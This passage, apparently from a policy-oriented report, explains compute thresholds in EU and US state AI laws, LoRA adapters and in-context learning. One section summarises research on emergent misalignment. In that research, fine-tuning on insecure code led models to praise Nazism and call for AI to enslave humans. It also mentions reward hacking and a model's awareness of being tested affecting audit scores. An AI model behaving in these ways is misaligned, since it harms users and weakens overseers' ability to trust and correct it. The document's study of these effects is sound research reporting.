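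Crossing the 10²⁵ threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest. The developer may use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it cannot rely on its safety measures to escape the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### California and New York

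California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, set the first compute threshold for frontier models in a US state statute. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. In Counsel Stack's copy of the definitions, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning is therefore covered, because its total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

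The definition does not mention synthetic data, reward models or discarded answers. If the figures in the European example were ten times larger, they would be 6 × 10²⁵ for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning updates and 3 × 10²⁵ for synthetic data. The total would be 8 × 10²⁵ without the synthetic data or 1.1 × 10²⁶ with it, and the text does not specify which to use. A developer could read "computing for the original training run" as the run alone, while a regulator could reply that the data was made solely for that run.

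The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but covered some smaller models made by distillation. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a model trained from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" counted as a frontier model if the computation for the distillation cost more than $5 million. At the price used earlier for SB 1047, $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the main threshold.

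Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended act in March 2026. It removed both the distillation clause and a requirement that the model cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) now closely follows California's, including the words on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A distilled student model counts only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53 did.

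| Computation | EU, ordinary model | EU, systemic-risk test | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning updates | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Writing answers for reinforcement learning | Unclear | Counts under the general rule | Probably counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Does not count | Counts | Unclear |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count | Unclear |
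| Training a reward model | Does not count | Does not count | Unclear |
| Training a distillation teacher | Does not count | Does not count | Does not appear to count |

Under both state laws, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model and must report serious safety incidents. These duties do not apply to a model whose training compute is below 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is. A separate test determines which companies qualify as "frontier developers", and those with revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

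### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the most developed case for using compute in regulation. They argue that compute tends to rise with capability and risk, that developers can measure it cheaply, and that outsiders have some ways to check it. Developers also know it early, because they have to plan their hardware before the main run starts, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. The European Commission relies on this when it tells developers to estimate their total compute before pretraining and to notify the Commission if the estimate is over the threshold.

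Another part of the argument is that a high threshold automatically excludes universities and small companies, which could not afford to reach it. Heim and Koessler propose compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. They would leave decisions about particular safeguards to evaluations of what the model can do.

With a filter of this kind, missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than flagging a harmless one, because closer review will clear the harmless model but nobody is required to review the dangerous one. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, fell below the threshold, using fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026, reporting on Kaplan's post).

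Counting more kinds of compute probably would not fix this. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company's figure already includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, and that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. Counting synthetic data might move a few above the threshold, if the figure doesn't already include it. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If they did, the threshold still covers Anthropic's largest models but misses others near the frontier.

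Kaplan attributes the change to better algorithms. In 机器之心's account of the post, he expects a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on one model, even with no limits on its research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. The European count leaves out experiments that produce only knowledge. A company could therefore use a lot of compute to discover a more efficient method, and a regulator would then count less compute for every model trained with it.

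Thresholds also count all operations equally, whatever stage of training they belong to. Kaplan thinks the stage matters for safety. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to chase scores in unintended ways. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through post-training together. In an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, the scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the strongest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretraining helps alignment. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have lowered its score. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it gives some reason to doubt that 10²⁴ operations carry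 the same risk in pretraining as in reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has responded by asking for a lower threshold as well as attention to capabilities. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He also said relying on the higher figure had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes its training is more efficient. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving, although large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

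The disclosure is a stronger argument against relying on 10²⁶ alone than against using compute at all. A threshold is still an easy way to learn that a large run is coming, and no capability test can give that warning before the run begins. The EU's rules can handle efficient models better because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and it can also adjust the threshold through secondary legislation. SB 53's definition has no comparable exception for a highly capable model below 10²⁶. California's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but the Legislature has to adopt it, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California’s SB 53*.

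Lowering the compute threshold would help for only a limited time. Nesov guesses that improvements in pretraining during 2026 cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three. Two more improvements of that size would cut it by a further factor of nine, almost the tenfold difference between 10²⁶ and 10²⁵.

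## Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

A company that adapts someone else's language model usually trains it on thousands of examples, far too few to reach a compute threshold. Researchers have found that such small amounts of training often change a model's behaviour more than the amount of training would suggest.

### Fine-tuning on chosen answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts paired with good answers and continues gradient updates on these pairs. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the developer normally counts it only for the answer tokens, so the model learns to write answers, not prompts.

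Because the model has the same number of parameters in pretraining and fine-tuning, fine-tuning's share of compute depends only on the number of tokens. If a model was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, one pass through 6,000 fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens each takes a millionth of the pretraining compute.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Memory is often the main practical obstacle, because the training software has to store several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Each customised version is also a complete copy of the model, which for GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes.

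### How an adapter works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

> W becomes W + BA

B is tall with only a few columns, and A is wide with only a few rows. The number of columns in B equals the number of rows in A, and this number is the adapter's rank. Training changes B and A but leaves W fixed.

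A small case shows how the multiplication works. Let B be a single column (1, 2, 0) and A a single row (0.1, 0, 0.3). Each entry of BA is a number from B times a number from A:

> first row of BA: 0.1, 0, 0.3
>
> second row of BA: 0.2, 0, 0.6
>
> third row of BA: 0, 0, 0

A rank-1 adapter uses six trained numbers to set all nine entries of a 3-by-3 update matrix. Every row must be a multiple of A, which limits the changes the adapter can make. A rank-8 adapter adds eight such matrices together, which allows a wider range of changes.

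The saving grows with the size of the matrix. For one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the count is

> full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 trained numbers
>
> LoRA at rank 8: (4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536 trained numbers

The adapter has one trained number for every 256 in the original matrix. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the original model.

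For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 4 to two kinds of matrix and got a 35-megabyte adapter file, one ten-thousandth the size of the model. Storing a hundred customised versions this way would take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

### Merged or kept separate

After training, a developer can compute W + BA and save the result as an ordinary model file, or keep the adapter in its own file and have the software add its effect each time the model runs. In the earlier toy model, this is the choice between storing 3.8 and storing 3 and 0.8 separately. The outputs are the same apart from rounding error.

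Some legal wording nevertheless makes the choice look important. California's vetoed SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting a covered model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Training a separate adapter exposes the model to data but leaves its weights unchanged. Merging the adapter later changes the weights by simple addition, without using any data. A lawyer could argue from the literal wording that neither step was fine-tuning, although a court would probably have considered the two together. The AI Act's definition of training data avoids this problem because it can cover numbers in a separate file, as it can with soft prompts.

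Whether an adapter is merged into the model or stored separately has no effect on what users see, so it would make little sense for a developer's duties to depend on it. The choice does matter for evidence and enforcement, though. An investigator can switch off a separate adapter and check whether a fault disappears, which is the comparison with an unmodified copy that Hacker and Holweg recommend. Someone who has only the merged file can't recover the original weights without knowing BA, the update that was added to them. An adapter file is also useless without the base model, so publishing one is different from releasing a complete model.

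Separate adapters also complicate model registers. One server can keep many adapters in memory and run them all on a single base model. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) lists this among LoRA's advantages. A register with one entry per base model would show one model even when customers are using dozens of different ones.

### How closely adapters match full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines, an AI company, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and reached the same final loss, provided that the adapter was applied to all layers and had enough capacity for the information in the data. On larger datasets, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and learning slowed. In some settings, LoRA also performed worse than full fine-tuning when each update averaged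 over a large batch of examples.

Later results are mostly consistent with this, with a small advantage for full fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran 72 matched comparisons on nine models and four datasets from real customers. Full fine-tuning equalled or beat LoRA on loss in every comparison, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement while training between 3.1 and 12.6 per cent as many parameters.

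*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a larger gap on the task of classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with full fine-tuning scoring 84.6 per cent and LoRA 82.6. The step size chosen in advance was four times the best value for both methods, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. The poor step size could therefore account for the whole gap. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), LoRA and several newer variants likewise performed about equally well once each had a suitable step size.

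LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined the directions along which each weight matrix acts most strongly. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing directions slightly, while LoRA often added strong new ones unlike any in the original matrix, which the researchers called "intruder dimensions".

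The intruder dimensions also affected performance outside the task. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them, the models got better at predicting their pretraining text and lost very little accuracy on the new task. LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning, but with some settings it forgot more, even though accuracy on the task was nearly identical. Models fine-tuned with LoRA on one task after another accumulated intruder dimensions and tended to forget more of the earlier tasks. A developer who tested only the newly trained task would not have detected these effects.

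### Thirteen trained numbers

An ordinary LoRA adapter can be no smaller than rank 1. On Qwen2.5-7B, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a rank 1 adapter has about 2.5 million trained numbers and a rank 32 adapter has 81 million. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller adapter, TinyLoRA, which takes the strongest directions of each original matrix and mixes them using fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only a short list of multipliers, and all the matrices can share the same list.

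They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, accuracy rose from 76 to 91 per cent. The size of this gain is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper uses another team's figure of 88.2 per cent for the untrained model. Harder tests give a clearer picture. These are results for the same model after training on more difficult problems, with the average taken over GSM8K and five other maths tests:

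| Trained numbers | GSM8K (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 54.6 |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7 | 55.2 |

Thirteen numbers produced about two-thirds of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion.

Twenty-six bytes can't store much mathematical knowledge, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Morris and colleagues suggest that it had the knowledge and needed only to change its style, perhaps by writing out longer solutions. This fits the evidence that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly make existing skills more reliable. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers further support. It describes an adapter, with under half a per cent as many parameters as the model, that learned to imitate a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The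 adapter needed only 100 problems to match that version's accuracy on two maths tests.

Reinforcement learning suits tiny adapters because each attempt yields so little information. Thinking Machines calculated that a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits if each reward conveys one bit, right or wrong. By comparison, a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million trained parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of an answer, including details that don't affect whether the answer is correct. With 13 trained parameters, it raised the GSM8K score from 76 to only 83 per cent.

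This evidence is also limited to maths. Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models responded much less to the smallest adapters.

TinyLoRA also shows how slippery it is to count changed weights. After merging, those 13 numbers alter nearly every entry in every matrix they apply to, so the count could be 13 or several billion. Nor does a tiny adapter mean a tiny amount of computation. The GSM8K run had 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the set, which makes 90,000 attempts. If an attempt averages 300 tokens, generating the text and training on it takes

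> 6 × (7.6 × 10⁹) × (2.7 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Nearly all of that goes on passing signals through weights that stay frozen.

### Emergent misalignment

The developer wanted the model to get better at maths, but the more worrying evidence concerns changes that nobody asked for. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Each answer contained a security flaw and gave no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks.

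The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers recommended crimes, praised Nazi ideology or argued that AI should enslave humans. A second model graded the answers for harm and coherence. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The team first released the finding in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

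Three control experiments help to narrow down the cause:

- Training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself.
- Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models typically still refused such requests.
- The same insecure code had no similar effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security.

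The last control is the most revealing because it changed only the request, not the answers. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

The training data does not have to look harmful either. The team instructed a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then removed the instruction from the data. Fine-tuning on the resulting 14,927 sequences also caused misalignment, mostly when the test questions were formatted similarly to the training examples. A person checking the dataset might notice that 666 and 911 appeared fairly often, but would find no harmful advice.

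### Replications and weak points

Other groups soon found the effect with different data and much smaller updates. Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues' summary, up to 40 per cent of the resulting answers were misaligned. The effect appeared in chat models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 trained parameters.

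Measured rates of emergent misalignment depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original GPT-4o result was 20 per cent on the eight selected questions but 6 per cent on a set of 48 that the team had fixed in advance. Six per cent is still a lot for a model that started at zero, but people usually quote the higher figure.

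Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the broadest comparison. They trained adapters for eight open models on 13 datasets with the same rank and settings throughout, then tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside its training data. They score the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

> score = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

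If a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 55 per cent afterwards, its score is the increase (0.45) divided by the largest possible increase (0.9), which is 0.5. Averaged over all the datasets, the scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Model size did not predict the score, since Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B scored 0.217. Control adapters, trained on the same prompts with good answers, scored close to zero.

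Ministral's high score may partly reflect damage to the model, since it also lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability. The adapter for Qwen3.8 had almost no effect, possibly because it did not modify an important part of that model's unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they cannot tell how much the results vary between runs.

In their results for the insecure-code dataset, the misalignment rate on the original eight questions averaged 0.00 across the eight models, but discriminatory answers increased on the wider tests. A developer using only those eight questions would have concluded that the fine-tuning was harmless.

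Ordinary fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can also weaken a model's safety behaviour in the simpler sense of making it refuse fewer dangerous requests.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

On one account, a pretrained model already contains something like a set of characters, and bad examples strengthen an unpleasant one. Nadaf looked for such a structure in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. He compared the model's internal activity on identical text when the speaker was described as reckless and when the speaker was described as cautious. The difference formed a similar pattern across four unrelated topics. Blocking that pattern during fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment without any training.

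The result is suggestive, but blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment does not separate learning that advice from its spread to other behaviour. It also covers only one model. In Nadaf's own runs with insecure code, the control in which the code was for teaching gave slightly more misaligned answers than the version without that purpose (4.5 to 8.0 per cent against 1.8 to 5.2 per cent). The effect of intent in GPT-4o may therefore not carry over to smaller models.

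Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning changes the model's character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data. The more similar the prompt, the more harmful the answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This pattern did not appear when models were instructed to play an evil character. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent, although the content was the same. This may explain why training on insecure code had so little effect on answers to the eight questions, which are ordinary conversation.

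The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a model could have a reckless pattern that fine-tuning strengthens mainly for prompts resembling the training data. In both, much of the outcome depends on what was in the model before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards. That would help explain how a tiny update can have a large effect, since the update would be redirecting something that pretraining had already built. A developer might one day use such measurements to predict trouble before training, but Li and colleagues relied on a grading model whose scores had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human scores, and they tested no model above 32 billion parameters.

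### Frozen weights and trivial fine-tunes

Making a LoRA adapter is training under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, because the developer uses gradient updates to fit the adapter's weights to data. A company that wanted to avoid the word "training" might argue that LoRA does not count, since the base model's weights never change and deleting the adapter restores the original behaviour. But while the adapter is in use, its weights help to determine every answer.

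The argument also proves too much. Any full fine-tune can be written as the original matrix plus a matrix of changes:

> new W = W + change

A developer could freeze W, train a full-sized matrix of changes and store it separately. This would differ from full fine-tuning only in how the weights are stored, but by the company's argument it would not count as training either. Hu and colleagues note that LoRA roughly approaches full fine-tuning as its rank increases, so there is no obvious rank above which adaptation would start to count as training.

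The opposite claim, that most fine-tunes are too trivial to regulate, is stronger. The control adapters in Domingues and colleagues' tests caused almost no misalignment, and fine-tuning a model on a company's house style is presumably closer to training those controls than to training on the insecure code. A law that treated every fine-tune as a new model would mostly produce paperwork about harmless changes.

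The size of a fine-tuning run does not show whether it is harmless. Betley and colleagues trained models on secure and insecure code in very similar ways, with the same number of examples, and only the insecure code produced broad misalignment. A compute threshold, including the one-third test for modifiers, would treat the two runs alike, as would any rule based on the number of weights trained or changed.

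Training all 7.6 billion weights of the Qwen model improved its average maths score by only five points more than training 13 parameters did. The number of weights changed and the compute spent are therefore poor guides to how much a model's behaviour has changed, whether those figures are large or small.

Compute and the number of trained parameters are better guides to how much new material a model could have absorbed than to how much its behavior has changed. In Thinking Machines' experiments, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning when the dataset was too big for them, and training only 13 parameters was not much use for learning from written answers. A small compute figure is decent evidence that a fine-tune did not teach the model a large new body of knowledge, but weak evidence that the model still behaves as it did when its original developer tested it.

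## In-context learning

A company can often change a model's behaviour without training even a small adapter, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. For example, a language model given three English phrases with their French translations, then a fourth English phrase, will usually translate the fourth. This is called in-context learning. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes it as still poorly understood.

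### Two meanings of "learn"

In-context learning improves a model's answers only while the examples are in its context. Once they are removed, the model is exactly as it was before, whereas a person who learns French still knows it the next day. Ku, Griffiths and Chan, in *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, contrast the permanent refinement of a model's weights with the "ephemeral" adjustment that context produces.

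The ability to learn in context comes from training. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an outer loop, in which gradient updates train the model on a wide range of tasks, and an inner loop, in which the trained model adapts to new examples with its weights fixed. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, only the outer loop counts as training.

Some researchers have argued that in-context learning is also a kind of training, because the forward pass may carry out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. If so, a law that covered fine-tuning but not prompting would treat the same calculation in two different ways.

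### A gradient step inside the forward pass

Nearly all language models are transformers, a network design built around attention. Attention scores how relevant each token in the context is to the current one, then adds up information from those tokens, weighted by the scores. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proved that a simplified attention layer can produce exactly the same result as one gradient update.

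A small case shows how. The examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), where each pair is an input and its right answer, and the task is to give the answer for an input of 3. An ordinary learner would fit a single weight w, so that the output is w × input. Suppose w starts at 0, and the loss is half the mean squared error:

> loss = ½ × average of (w × input − right answer)²

The half cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating a square, so the gradient is just the average of error × input over the two examples:

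> gradient = [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] ÷ 2 = −5
>
> new weight = 0 − 0.4 × (−5) = 2

With a step size of 0.4, one update takes the weight from 0 to 2, and the answer for an input of 3 is 6.

The simplified layer, called linear attention, has no w to update. It multiplies the new input by each example's input to get a relevance score, multiplies each score by that example's answer, and scales the total by the step size divided by the number of examples:

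> scores: 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6
>
> output = (0.4 ÷ 2) × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

Both methods give the same answer because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent first condenses the examples into a weight of 2, then applies it to the input. Attention uses the input from the start and never computes that weight. For an input of 5, both give 10, but attention has to go through the examples again. If somebody deletes the examples, the fitted model still gives 10, while the attention layer gives 0.

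The exact match depends on several assumptions. Linear attention leaves out softmax, a step in ordinary attention that turns the scores into positive shares adding up to 1. With softmax, the layer would take a weighted average of the answers 2 and 4, and the match would no longer be exact. The starting weight also has to be zero or close to it, each token must hold an input together with its answer, and the layer's own weights need particular values. Changing the step size from 0.4 to 0.2 would make both methods give 3.

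Those values can arise through training. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on regression problems with ten examples each, and the layers made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. The team expected its findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) independently reached a similar result in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, using a more complicated design that needs several layers for one step. They found gradient descent only in small models. Larger ones behaved more like exact least squares, which calculates the best-fitting line directly. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) proposes another, faster algorithm that also uses the curvature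 of the error. So researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers use even for fitting straight lines.

### Context as a temporary weight change

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general version of the argument, which doesn't depend on gradient descent or simplified attention. It proves that a model given a context produces the same output as it would without the context but with some of its weights changed.

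Take the toy model with a weight of 3 again, and suppose attention supplies its input. Without any context the input is 2 and the output is 6. With some context the input becomes 3 and the output 9. A model with a weight of 4.5 would also have produced 9 from the original input of 2, so this context is equivalent to a weight change of 1.5:

> equivalent change = weight × (input with context − input without) ÷ input without
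>
> = 3 × (3 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5

In a real network the weight is a matrix, and the smallest change to it that reproduces the effect of the context always has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter. Dherin and colleagues checked the formula for this change on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems. The model's outputs with the context matched its outputs with the changed weights and no context to within about a millionth.

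A prompt differs from a temporary adapter because an adapter is one fixed change that applies to every question, whereas the change equivalent to a prompt depends on the question. If the same context moves another question's input from 4 to 5, the equivalent change is 3 × (5 − 4) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The team did build a fixed "thought patch" that approximated one context across many questions, and it worked better when they used more sample questions to build it. However, they tested it on regression problems with a single-layer network.

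The equivalence also holds for any context and any weights, even the random weights of an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient-descent form of their result follows from simple algebra, since any series of weight changes can be written that way with a suitably chosen loss. They offer other evidence of real learning, including that the equivalent changes closely tracked ordinary fine-tuning on the same regression examples. But the equivalence alone is no reason to count prompting as training, because by that standard typing "hello" would train the model, and because the hardware never computes the changed weights.

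### What full-size language models do

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, accept that a transformer can simulate gradient descent but doubt that real language models do. The earlier experiments used models trained only on regression problems in a fixed format, whereas language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. The hand-built design from von Oswald and colleagues also requires more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and the matrices in LLaMA-7B are far less sparse.

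Another objection is that a language model's answers often change when the examples in its prompt are reordered, whereas a gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order because it adds up their contributions. Some gradient methods do depend on order because they take examples one at a time, but LLaMA-7B was still more sensitive to the order of examples in its prompt than to their order in training with those methods.

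Shen and colleagues then tested LLaMA-7B on four text-classification datasets, giving it the same one to eight examples either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. In-context learning was usually more accurate, and the two methods led the model to assign high probability to different tokens. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached 42 per cent accuracy at sorting news articles by topic. Fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach 69 per cent, comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples.

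These tests can't rule out gradient descent in some small part of the network, because nobody can search every part. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, later found that in-context learning was significantly more similar to a modified version of gradient descent that respected the order of the layers. In a forward pass, an early layer can't use anything that later layers compute, whereas ordinary training sends the error signal back from the end of the network. But a claim of resemblance is weaker than the original claim, and the gradient-descent account looks at best partly right for real language models.

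On a rival account, the examples mostly identify which task the model should do. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) models pretraining text as a mixture of many hidden tasks and concludes that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. The worked example also fits this account. Suppose a model has already learned the rules "add one" and "double". The pair (1, 2) fits both, so the model would split its prediction for an input of 3 between 4 and 6. The pair (2, 4) fits only doubling, so the prediction becomes 6. The gradient step gave the same answer, but here the model has selected a rule it already had. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise treats a model's output as a prediction based on how likely each hidden concept is given the context.

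Whether a method adds anything new to a model is a poor test of whether it counts as training. Short runs of reinforcement learning seem mostly to bring out skills a model already has, and the adapter with 13 trained numbers seemed to do the same, yet both are plainly training. The fact that a model is only identifying a task it already knows is therefore not enough to rule out in-context learning as training.

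### How context and fine-tuning generalise

Experiments that give a model the same information in context and through fine-tuning are more useful to a regulator than the debate over mechanism. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using invented facts that could not have been in the model's pretraining data.

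One dataset described fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, every training example gave the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model answered almost perfectly when the whole dataset was in its context. After fine-tuning on the same text, it scored close to zero because it always chose names that had appeared as answers in training. In-context learning also did much better than fine-tuning on syllogisms built from nonsense words, such as "all troff are glon and all glon are yomp, so all troff are yomp."

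The gap narrowed on a more realistic dataset of about 2,200 short documents. The researchers took real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the documents supported them. In-context learning was still better overall, even though the model saw only an eighth of the documents at a time, but it had little advantage on categories with only one fact in the documents.

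Lampinen and colleagues moved the advantage of in-context learning into the weights. They had a model read the training documents in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and inferences, then added this text to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model often did better than in-context learning. The European Commission's cumulative count would normally include the computation used to write the extra text, as private synthetic data, but not the computation used to make the same inferences while answering a user.

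The study covers one model, now several generations old, and the nonsense words may have made some tasks harder than real words would have. It still undermines the assumption that fine-tuning always makes information more usable than a prompt does.

Weights can also override the context. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives examples in which the prompt says that a person with an invented name lives in an invented city, then asks where the person lives. The original model repeats the city from the prompt, but a fine-tuned version sometimes names a different city stored in its weights. Developers therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model will use corrections added to its prompt.

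There is less evidence about whether narrow examples in a prompt can cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues found this effect after fine-tuning on insecure code but could not reproduce it with in-context learning. A related effect does seem to occur in context, at least sometimes. Fine-tuning a model on harmless facts about a historical figure, without naming the person, can lead it to adopt that person's values when it answers unrelated questions. The LessWrong post *in context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in a prompt can produce this kind of shift without fine-tuning, although they did not for three of the original datasets, which covered German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. A prompt can evidently change more than the task it describes, but these results don't show how often this happens or how severe the changes are.

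### Testing whether it is learning

One way to decide whether in-context learning counts as learning is to test models against a formal definition. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) uses a standard one from computer science, which requires a learner that has seen examples to keep its error on new inputs within a limit, even if those inputs come from a different distribution. The definition does not require the learner to store anything, so in-context learning can qualify.

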